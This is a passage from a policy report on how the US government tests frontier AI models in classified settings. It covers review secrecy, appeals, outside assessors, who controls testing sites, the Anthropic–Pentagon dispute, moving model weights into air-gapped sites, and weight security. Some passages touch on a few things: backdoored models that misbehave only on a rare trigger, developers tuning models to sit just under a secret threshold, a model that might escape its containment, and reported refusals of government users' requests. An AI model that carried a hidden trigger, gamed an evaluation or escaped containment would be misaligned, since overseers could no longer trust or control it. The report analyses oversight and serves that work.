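Meanwhile the White House was taking closer control of CAISI, which by October had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's staff had been informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The administration's new AI task force does not include CISA, although the June order made CISA one of the three agencies in charge of the review. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could struggle to work with critical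 infrastructure operators.

### The request to hold models back from Britain

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the United States had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

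The security argument has some logic. If a new model can find flaws in American government networks, each additional team with access increases the risk that the model could leak before the flaws are fixed. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence allies, and if its testers have to wait while the American review takes its full 30 days, either the release is delayed or they get less time. A second team with its own methods also provides a check on the first, which is valuable when the first does not publish its results.

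The administration dropped the request within about two and a half weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited on October 12 in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies had confirmed the reversal by then. Because the framework is secret, it is unclear whether it has a rule on sharing models with foreign governments that could revive the request.

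### The case for secrecy

Keeping a hacking test's questions private keeps them out of training data, and keeping its threshold secret stops a developer from tuning a model to score just below it and avoid review.

Results can also help attackers. From a detailed report that a model is excellent at breaking into industrial control systems, a foreign intelligence service can learn which model to steal, and criminals can learn which model's safeguards are worth getting around. If the testers also describe how they got the model to perform, the report gives attackers part of the instructions. The case for secrecy is strongest for unreleased models. After a release, attackers can find out a good deal by trying the model themselves, so hiding a general score protects less and less, while still keeping it from hospitals and banks that might have used it to prepare.

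De Mooy argues that classification should protect a review's technical findings, but not its existence, length or outcome. She wants the government to publish yearly statistics and announce promptly when it restricts a model. She cites export control as a precedent, since for decades the government published thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

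The precedent doesn't transfer perfectly, because nobody can measure a model's hacking ability as simply as counting the bits in an encryption key. The nearest public measure is the amount of computing used in training, and De Mooy acknowledges its weaknesses. Developers can stay just under a limit, better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing, and a small amount of further training can change what a model can do without exceeding the limit. She would use a public measure only to tell developers that a review is coming, and base the decision on the tests. That seems workable, and it would reveal little that a competent foreign agency could not guess.

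### Errors, conflicts and appeals

The main objection to the secrecy is that outsiders cannot catch mistakes, and some mistakes are certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benchmark has 100 tasks and a model becomes covered if it solves at least 50. A model with a 45% chance of solving each task would still reach 50 in about 18% of tests by luck. Mistakes in the other direction are probably more common, because a model can fail when testers give it poor tools or too little time. The public would then get a dangerous model before trusted partners had time to fix their systems. Published tests have the same problems, but other researchers can repeat them and point out mistakes.

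The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The official best placed to notice a bad benchmark is therefore the one who approved it.

The NSA also has its own uses for these models. "We want access to all the models", its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. The agency is already testing Mythos on US defenses and assessing how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting that Defense One cites. An agency that wants early access to good hacking tools has a reason to set the threshold low, since labeling a model as covered triggers the request for access. There is no evidence that the NSA has done so, and outsiders could not tell if it had. But few organizations know as much about hacking,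 and a tester with no operational experience might make worse errors.

Developers can't do much about a finding they think is wrong. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." A company may not even learn of its assessment. De Mooy wants developers to receive the decision in writing, with the evidence and reasoning only narrowly redacted, and to have a right of appeal to another government authority. She also wants the government to release a model when the review period ends unless it can name a legal power to hold the model longer.

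An appeal need not expose secrets to the public, because companies that run models on classified networks need cleared staff anyway, and those people could examine the evidence in a secure room. Time is a more serious difficulty. A hearing during a 30-day window would take days the testers need, and a hearing afterward would come too late for a developer that had already delayed a launch. Appeals would probably help later models, by correcting the benchmark, more than they would help the model in dispute.

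### Outside assessors

A Federation of American Scientists plan by Mingyan Liu would bring in assessors who already hold clearances. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess frontier models. Universities and nonprofits run these centers under long-term government contracts that restrict outside work, so the centers do not depend on money from the AI companies they would assess. They would report to the agencies, which would still make the final decision. Separately, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

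This would address uncaught errors fairly well, because a second group of experts could see the secret questions, run them again and tell the NSA where it had gone wrong. It would do less about independence. The centers are independent of AI companies but not of the government that funds them. The NSA itself sponsors one of the suggested assessors, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that center would be a strange choice to check the NSA's work. The others look better, though all of them rely on defense money. The public would learn little more than it does now, since the assessors' reports would presumably be classified too.

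Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but argues that this is manageable because the centers already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This addresses the concern about building new facilities better than the concern about delay, which the proposal doesn't estimate. If a center needed two weeks with each model, either the review would grow from 30 days to 44 or the NSA would lose almost half of its time. The plan follows FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, whose approvals have often taken many months. Trump refused to sign a 90-day version of the order, so it would be hard to get his approval for a longer window. Each additional site that holds a copy of the weights would also need protection.

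Much of the benefit is available without the delay. A center could check the benchmark before any model arrives, by looking for broken tasks, trying it on older models and testing whether the threshold makes sense. It could also review a sample of the NSA's decisions after the models are on sale. This would come too late to help a developer that had received a wrong decision, but it would show whether the NSA's decisions are usually right. NIST could publish its criteria for trusted partners at any time without delaying any model.

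## Who owns and operates the sites

The NNSA's red team tested Anthropic's model Claude on a cloud owned by Amazon. Anthropic could have prevented the tests by withholding the model, Amazon by declining to host it, and the NNSA by cancelling them. Other classified sites divide these powers differently, which matters mainly when the parties are in a dispute, as Anthropic and the Pentagon were in 2026.

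### Four kinds of site

The federal government owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, but private contractors run them. Triad National Security manages Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), so most of the scientists there work for Triad, though they hold government clearances. The government owns the buildings and the supercomputers, but a company that supplies a model normally keeps ownership of the weights and licenses a copy to the laboratory.

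The intelligence agencies mostly rent the computing power for their classified AI models. They run the models primarily on Amazon's cloud, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Amazon owns the data centers and the chips, and cleared Amazon employees keep them running, while the agencies supply the people who use the models. These data centers are physically separate from Amazon's ordinary ones, which can't be quickly converted for classified work, so an agency that needs more chips than the classified cloud has must wait for Amazon to build more capacity.

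Cloud companies also help decide which models get in. Before a new Claude model goes into use on the Pentagon's systems, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work. A provider that found a security problem could presumably refuse to host the model.

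Contractors want to offer a third arrangement. On July 30, 2026, the defense contractor Leidos and CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to large developers, announced a plan to put CoreWeave's platform inside data centers accredited as SCIFs. Leidos would handle accreditation, secure design, cyber operations and adapting the system to each agency's work, according to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026). The companies want to sell a classified cloud for training and running models. They would also offer cyber ranges, closed practice networks that would be directly useful for testing because an agency could see how an AI attack unfolds.

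So far the plan is mostly an announcement. CoreWeave's filing says it depends on funding from Congress and on definitive agreements that the companies had not yet signed. It is also unclear who would own the buildings and the chips. The Next Web argues that clearance, rather than chip supply, holds such projects back. That is true for CoreWeave, which already had more than a gigawatt of active power for its customers, but the agencies are still short of chips because they can't use those in unaccredited buildings.

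The agencies also own data centers, such as the NSA's in Utah. No outside company owns these sites, so only the agency and the developer could prevent a test there. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies did not budget enough in past years to build facilities for the newest chips. The agencies' own data centers therefore probably can't run the largest models well.

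| Site | Building | Chips | Weights | Cleared staff | Who can refuse or stop a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory, such as Los Alamos | Federal government | Federal government | Developer | Mostly the contractor's (Triad) | NNSA at any time; developer before delivery, and later if its contract lets it review uses |
| Company's classified cloud, such as Amazon's | Cloud company | Cloud company | Developer | Cloud company's for the machines; agency's or its contractors' for the test | Agency or cloud company at any time; developer before delivery |
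| Contractor-built system, such as CoreWeave and Leidos propose | Unclear | Unclear, perhaps CoreWeave | Developer | Probably Leidos's for the site; agency's for the test | Agency or the contractors, depending on the contract; developer before delivery |
| Agency's own data center | Agency | Agency | Developer | Agency's and its contractors' | Agency at any time; developer before delivery |

The entries for contractor-built systems and agency data centers are partly inferred, because nobody has published the contracts. The government can also train its own model or download one with public weights, in which case no developer can refuse it access.

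A developer has most of its power before it delivers a model because it can do very little afterward. According to the district court's order, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic also can't see the prompts. The version of Claude for national security users includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic's usage policy is only a contractual limit, and the company would have trouble detecting a breach.

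Preventing developers from watching their models or switching them off during tests suits testers fairly well. A developer that could watch its model answer classified questions would learn the questions, and one that could switch the model off might do so when the results looked bad. But the developer can still decline to deliver its next model, and the field moves so fast that a year-old model is of little use.

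### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement with the national laboratories (*Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). It would work with Microsoft to install o1, or another model from the same series, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the same day that it would move Venado to a classified network and share it with the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. On August 28, the laboratory reported that Venado, which has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, had moved and was now running o3, a newer OpenAI model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

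Almost seven months passed between the two announcements. Much of that time may have gone into moving the computer rather than installing the model, and later models should be quicker to install now that the network exists. But three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, the laboratory described o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Government testers who get a model for at most 30 days, as under the June 2026 executive order, can't wait months for it to be installed.

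Almost all the uses that OpenAI and the laboratory described were research. Scientists would use the model to study how plutonium ages, look for new treatments for disease, protect the power grid and work on problems in physics. One item on the August list, "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", comes closer to testing. It could mean checking whether o3 refuses dangerous questions or using o3 to improve other screening, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but the laboratory did not say which.

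The testing described was separate from the new agreement and came before it. Los Alamos had helped assess o1's reasoning, and OpenAI had worked with wet laboratories there to assess whether advanced models could help someone create a bioweapon. OpenAI expected the new agreement to lead to broader safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but this was not a commitment.

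By August 2025, Los Alamos had most of what OpenAI had lacked when it assessed o1 for nuclear risks. A strong model, o3, was running on a classified network, and the people using it knew how nuclear weapons work. They will have noticed some of what o3 gets right, but daily use can't replace a test with fixed questions, recorded grades and a version of the model that doesn't refuse to answer. OpenAI and the laboratory don't appear to have announced such a test. The deployment on Venado is good evidence that a weapons laboratory can host a frontier model, but it gives little reason to think anyone there has checked one for nuclear risks.

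OpenAI kept some say over the most sensitive uses. For nuclear security work, the agreement provides for "careful and selective review of use cases" and for advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with clearances. Without such researchers, the company could not find out what the laboratories were doing with its model. OpenAI did not say whether these researchers can veto a project or only advise against it. If they can veto a project, they could presumably also refuse a test.

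### What Anthropic withheld

Until 2026 Anthropic was a trusted supplier. According to the district court's order, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive hacking and analyzing foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without a human decision.

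In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind.

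The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Its strongest evidence is a meeting in December 2025. According to Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders said there that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander could hardly wait for a supplier's approval mid-operation. But the Pentagon could have bought another model for the uses Anthropic prohibited, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch.

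Neither restriction concerned testing, and Anthropic was not refusing to allow red-teaming of Claude. A contract that covered only tests could have left out both restrictions.

### What the government did in reply

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or take Claude without Anthropic's restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the President compel companies to meet defense needs. The district court found these threats hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

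Anthropic refused, and President Trump issued his order to the agencies on February 27. The formal designation followed a few days later. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The 2010 law behind the designation lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive systems on the grounds that an adversary might sabotage those systems.

The President's order affected the nuclear testers almost at once. On March 2 the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that used NNSA funding and Anthropic's models, and issued stop-work orders to the company. This is the best public evidence that the nuclear tests of Claude at least paused. It isn't conclusive, because the red teaming may have run under an arrangement that the orders did not cover. Offices in the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also removed Anthropic's products from their systems.

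Most of these measures hurt the supplier but also end the government's access to the model. That may be acceptable when several companies sell similar tools, but a tester can't substitute one model for another, because the NNSA can't learn whether Claude is harmless by testing GPT-5.6. Only the Defense Production Act would have given the government access to the model, and the government did not use it. Even if it had, a reluctant developer could have handed over the weights but given little help in getting the best performance out of them, which would have made the test less informative.

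### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California suspended both the President's order to the agencies and the designation under the 2010 law. On August 27, she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

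The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. When it became clear that the company had no such access, the government argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. This is a real technical problem, because a model that misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger could pass most tests. But it applies to every supplier, and the district court noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon also didn't explain in its records why its own tests of each new version would miss the problem.

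On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the designation under the other law, which dates from 2018. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court held, two to one, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on regulating AI.

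Lin had also seen evidence of refusals, but gave it less weight. In her example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Refusals also hinder testers. A government that holds the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing, if its contract allows, but the developer can usually do it faster and with less damage to the model's abilities. A supplier can therefore weaken a test just by delivering the standard version.

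Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence without the number of requests the court turned down, but the split between the judges and the conflict with Lin's ruling probably make a rehearing more likely.

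For now the military can keep Claude out of its systems, and it has nearly finished removing it. On September 10, about two weeks after the President's six-month deadline, Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who made it.

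The NNSA belongs to the Energy Department. The designation that the appeals court upheld concerns the Pentagon's purchases, so it probably doesn't prevent the NNSA from testing Claude. Lin found that the Energy Department's order to stop using Anthropic's products was illegal, but her ruling still lets agencies end their work with the company by lawful means. The NNSA can therefore resume the tests, but nobody outside the government can make it do so.

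### The NSA keeps Mythos

The NSA kept using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, which the agency is part of, had blacklisted the company. In April 2026 the NSA was one of roughly 40 organizations with access to the model, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. By May, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had authorized the NSA to continue, and the two sides were finalizing a classified contract, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. One practical reason was that Mythos could run on the agencies' older chips, while the newest versions of ChatGPT could not.

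The terms of that contract are hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's argument. They omitted "any lawful use" and barred use of the model on Americans' data. White House officials accepted this because the law already bars the NSA and the CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States, so the restriction ruled out little. They even wanted the contract to be a template for other companies. One part of the Pentagon thus gave Anthropic a version of a term that another part had punished it for requesting. The NSA wanted a model that was unusually good at hacking, and no other supplier could offer an equivalent that would run on the agency's machines.

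In late June, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's models were in force at the time, but there is no clear evidence that they were part of the Pentagon dispute. Defense One's August account of NSA work with Mythos suggests that the agency kept or regained some access, but neither side appears to have announced signing the contract.

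A developer's permission for one agency to use its model doesn't automatically extend to other agencies. In May, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, so the NSA needed a separate deal, even though OpenAI had supplied a model to the weapons laboratories the year before. If a government wants several agencies to test a model together, as in the TRAINS Taskforce, the developer's terms have to cover all of them.

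### Britain

According to Axios, the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through the UK AI Security Institute, a civilian body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the United States, the NSA has its own access to Mythos and is negotiating its own contract. CAISI, the nearest American equivalent of the institute, has lost influence to the NSA.

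When the government founded the institute in 2023, it promised priority access to publicly funded AI supercomputers, so the institute does not depend entirely on the developers' computers. These supercomputers now include Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. They are useful for research and for models with public weights. But to test a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT, the institute needs either a connection to the company's servers or a copy of the weights, and the company can refuse both. A university supercomputer would also need accreditation before anyone could put secret questions on it.

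Having a single institute deal with the developers reduces negotiation for everyone and lets the intelligence agencies use the institute's testing expertise. But if a developer stops supplying the institute, the agencies may lose their access too. This was a real possibility in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. Britain could not have responded as the Pentagon did, because both companies are American, their largest market is outside Britain, and a British ban on their products would mainly have hurt British users.

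## How a model is moved into a classified site

No government or company appears to have published a full procedure for moving a model's weights onto classified machines for testing. In its October 2024 memorandum, the White House called for tools to make such transfers fast and secure but did not describe any. The most detailed public account of a real transfer is a few lines about OpenAI's o3 in a news article.

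### The delivery of o3 to Los Alamos

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory was going to install the model on its supercomputer, Venado. Vox's reporter visited in January 2026, so he did not see the delivery, and he does not say who described it to him. In OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025), a recorded conversation, the company's Kevin Weil confirms that OpenAI installed a frontier model on Venado, but not how the model got there.

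The weights arrived between three and four months after OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement. About three to four months later, the laboratory reported that o3 was running on a classified network.

The order of events is slightly unclear. Vox reports that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research, and that the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network in August. Los Alamos National Laboratory dated the move only to "earlier this year". If Vox is right, o3 probably ran on an unclassified network first, and the laboratory then moved Venado to the classified network with the model already on it. In that case the guards were protecting OpenAI's property, since the model had not yet been used with any nuclear secrets.

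Moving the computer is a disruptive way to get a model into a classified site. Moving Venado cut off several scientific projects that had been using it, which is one reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Most sites will have to bring the model to a computer that is already classified, which takes more steps.

### Contract, packaging and delivery

Lawyers for the developer, the agency and, if it owns the machines, the cloud company first settle copying rights and liability for leaks. They also agree on how long the site may keep the weights, whether testers may retrain the model, and which version the developer will deliver. A freedom-of-information lawsuit showed that the Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). An agency that wants the same for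 a red team has to put it in the contract too. A first contract can take months, but a standing agreement signed before any particular model exists would remove most of that delay for later models.

The developer's engineers then build the package. Besides the weights, it needs the inference software, the settings, and every component that the software would normally download when it starts, because nobody inside the site can fetch a missing one. The software also has to run on the site's machines. Venado, for example, pairs Nvidia's AI chips with Arm-based processors, so engineers would have to rebuild any software written for the Intel-type processors in most servers. This can be slow if the developer has no similar machine to practice on.

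The engineers encrypt the finished package and compute its hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the package changes. They should send the decryption key and the hash by a different route from the package, so that a thief can't read the package and the site can tell whether anyone altered it on the way. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did this with o3.

A courier can carry the package on drives, as OpenAI's did. The developer is responsible for the drives until the site's security staff sign for them. The package can also go through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction, in this case into the classified network. Because the receiving computer can't report missing data back through the diode, the sending computer includes extra data that the receiver can use to repair gaps. The receiver then checks the result against the hash. The site's network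 staff run the diode. If a site doesn't have one, using a courier is much quicker than getting approval to install it.

### Scanning, loading and checking

The site's security staff first put the package on an isolated machine and scan it for malicious software. They need the decryption key for this, because a scanner can't read an encrypted file. The inference software usually takes longer to check than the weights, because it can include hundreds of open-source components and the staff have to decide whether each known flaw matters. The weights should contain only numbers, but one common file format can also hold instructions that run when a computer opens the file. A careful site would insist on a format that can't. These scans can't show whether the weights would make the model misbehave in some rare situation.

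System administrators at the site then load the model, which means spreading the weights across many chips and getting the chips to work together. If something fails, they can't just email the error message to the developer, because a log from a classified machine has to pass a security review before it leaves. Even a one-line fix then has to go through the same scanning as everything else brought in. A fault that would take an afternoon to fix outside the site could easily take a week. If the developer has engineers with security clearances, it can send one of them to the site instead.

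Next, the testers should check that the model behaves as it did outside the site. This is probably the easiest step to skip, since a badly installed model still writes fluent answers. The developer runs a fixed set of unclassified questions before shipping the model, and the testers run the same questions after loading it. They have to compare scores because the answers won't match word for word. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and most models generate text partly at random.

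If the set has 1,000 questions and the model gets about 70% of them right, two runs of a perfectly installed model could differ by up to about four percentage points by chance. A smaller loss of ability might therefore go unnoticed. Running the questions several times narrows the margin. Nearly all the likely faults, such as a wrong prompt format or a limit that cuts the model's reasoning short, make the model look weaker than it is, so a test could underestimate its dangerous abilities.

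### Approval and deletion

Before anyone enters a secret question into the model, a senior official at the agency has to accept the remaining risk in writing. The site and its network will already be accredited, but a new model and its software change the approved system. The paperwork starts early and the signature comes near the end, so any problem in scanning or loading delays the signature. The official also has little reason to hurry, since he or she would be at fault for a leak but probably not for a late test.

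An agency could approve the inference software and the machines once, and treat each new set of weights as an update. That would save a lot of time when a developer's models all run on the same software. The argument against this is that a new model can change the risk even if the software stays the same. A model that is much better at hacking may be able to escape a system that held its predecessor.

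After the test, the site's administrators delete the model. Very little can go back to the developer. A drive connected to a classified computer generally counts as classified too, so the site keeps or destroys it. If the testers retrained the model on secret material, the new weights may contain that material, so the developer's uncleared engineers can't have them. The site can make stored copies unreadable by destroying their encryption keys, if it never saved an unencrypted copy. The developer has to trust a certificate of deletion or send a cleared employee to watch.

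The agency may want to keep its copy of the model so that it can repeat a disputed test or compare the old model with a new one on new questions. These are good reasons, but the longer the copy exists, the more time someone has to steal it. A contract could let the site keep the copy for a fixed period and use it only for testing.

### Where the time goes

Copying the model takes almost none of the time needed to move it into a classified site. Leading developers do not publish the sizes of their models, but if a model has 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) stored at one byte each, the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second moves it in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At two bytes per parameter it would take 53 minutes, and on a link ten times slower the original file would take about four and a half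 hours. Encrypting, scanning and checking the file means reading it several more times, so the actual time might be closer to a day.

Approval can take months. On February 9, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it was putting a custom version of ChatGPT on the Pentagon's internal AI platform. In mid-June, the launch was due in early July, according to Kelley and Konkel (2026) in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT launched on August 31, after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work. The launch came 203 days after the announcement, nearly seven times the length of the longest review that a developer can offer under the June 2026 executive order.

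The comparison is a little unfair because the Pentagon's platform serves 3 million people, and a closed room with a dozen testers should be easier to approve. Some of the delay may also have been unrelated to security. But a classified test has requirements that an unclassified office tool doesn't, so there is little reason to expect approval within a few days unless the site has done most of the work in advance.

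The other obstacle is finding suitable hardware. The assumed model needs at least 20 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights, and more to work through long problems or serve several testers at once. The chips must have fast connections between them and be a type that the developer's software supports. Classified sites are short of such chips. A developer can compress a model to fit on fewer of them, but compression may make it less capable, and testers would then be evaluating a model that nobody outside the site uses.

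### What a model loses inside an air gap

Many models now search the web, run programs and use other software. Inside an air gap they cannot reach the web, and the other tools work only if somebody has brought them in. Brian Spears, who directs AI work at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, described how much tools matter in his conversation with Weil. In late 2024 he asked an early version of OpenAI's o1 a hard question about shock waves. It recommended Livermore's own simulation code, Hydra, but could not run code. A year later he worked on a different problem, in fusion, with a newer model that could write and run programs. In a few hours he reached a point that he thought should have taken months.

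The newer model was also better in other ways, so tools don't account for all of the difference. Still, a test without them will usually underestimate what a determined user could do. Testers can reduce this bias by bringing in programming tools, a library of published papers and a practice network for hacking tests. But a model that can search the site's secret documents will look more dangerous than it would be in the hands of a terrorist, who doesn't have those documents. Los Alamos keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data off any accessible network, Vox reports, so testers there would have to deliberately give a model access to that data.

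A model on a classified network also stops getting quick updates. By December 2025, when o3 had been on the classified network for only a few months, OpenAI had released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A test of the classified copy at that point would probably have understated the capabilities of the models OpenAI offered the public. It could also have overstated the risk if the developer had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards since delivery. Testers should report the result as applying only to the version they tested, on the date they tested it.

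The developer's engineers, who know how to get the best out of the model, usually stay outside too. Spears told Weil that he had become a much better user over the year, and that he would approach even the old o1 differently now. In the fusion problem, the newer model's first answer was "really bad", a plot of noise presented as a fine result. After he pointed this out, the model identified the error, and a long exchange led to what he was looking for. An automated test that graded only the first answer would have recorded a failure. Testers without practice or help will tend to underestimate a model for the same reason.

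A joint study by OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory examined whether AI could help novices use *E. coli* bacteria to make and purify insulin. According to the laboratory, OpenAI supplied the models and its knowledge of how they work, while the laboratory supplied technical expertise and designed the experiment. The study found ways in which AI can improve novices' skills at complex experiments, for good or bad purposes. In a classified test, this kind of cooperation requires the developer's engineers to have clearances. They could bias the results, because a developer generally wants its model to look safe, so they should help with the setup and leave the grading to the government.

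The developer also can't monitor the model, so it can't block suspicious requests or ban the people who send them, as it could on its own servers. Tests without this protection overstate what an ordinary customer could do. Monitoring also helps a developer notice technical faults, such as answers that stop halfway. At an air-gapped site, the testers have to save complete records and look for these faults themselves, or they may mistake a broken installation for a safe model.

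### Testing without moving the weights

Testers can avoid the transfer by calling the developer's servers from a government office, which is fast. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were available to agencies through a hosted service with FedRAMP authorization in August 2026, about a month after their broad launch. Testers get the current model with its usual tools, and the developer's engineers can help if something breaks.

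But the developer can see everything the testers send. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, warns that cloud providers have "complete visibility into client queries" and recommends air-gapped systems for sensitive work. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping or reading the questions, but the government would have trouble checking that it complied. The developer could also change the model during a test, perhaps in a routine update, and the testers might not notice.

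Testers can still keep the grades secret by sending unclassified questions, copying the answers to a classified site and having weapons scientists grade them there. The developer then sees the questions and the answers but not which answers were right. This works well for a fixed list of questions but less well for a conversation, because a weapons scientist who drops one line of questioning and pursues another reveals which answer looked promising.

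The government can also send cleared testers to the developer. The weights stay where they are, which is an advantage for an unreleased model that would be dangerous if stolen, and the developer's engineers are nearby. In an ordinary office, though, the developer can record every question and answer, and it learns who the testers are. The testers can silently use their classified knowledge to judge the answers, but they can't type classified information into the developer's machine or discuss it with the staff.

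If the developer builds an accredited room with its own chips, the testers can ask secret questions there without the developer's uncleared staff seeing them, and the weights only have to move within the building. But the room is in effect a small classified site, so most of the steps above still apply, including the scanning and the official's signature. The developer also may not get the chips back for commercial work afterward.

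| Way to reach the model | What the developer can observe | What the government must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights moved to a classified site | Almost nothing after delivery, unless its own cleared staff are present | Enough about the site's chips and software for the developer to build the package |
| Calls to the developer's servers | Every question and answer, and when the testers sent them | All the questions, but not the grades |
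| Cleared testers in the developer's ordinary offices | Every question and answer, and who the testers are | The questions and the testers' identities, but not the grades |
| Cleared testers in an accredited room at the developer | Who comes and for how long; the questions only if its cleared staff may see them | The testers' identities and the room's technical requirements |

An agency can combine these approaches. With at most 30 days before a release to trusted partners, it could start testing on the developer's servers on the first day, using questions it can safely reveal, while the site's staff scan and load a copy of the model for the secret ones. If the copy arrived late, the government would still have partial results. The early results would also give testers the baseline they need to tell whether the copy inside the site is working properly.

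## How model weights are protected inside the site

Encryption can protect a model's weights on the way into a classified site and in storage there. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who controls the machines may then be able to copy them.

The usual scale for judging this protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024) defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop:

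| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
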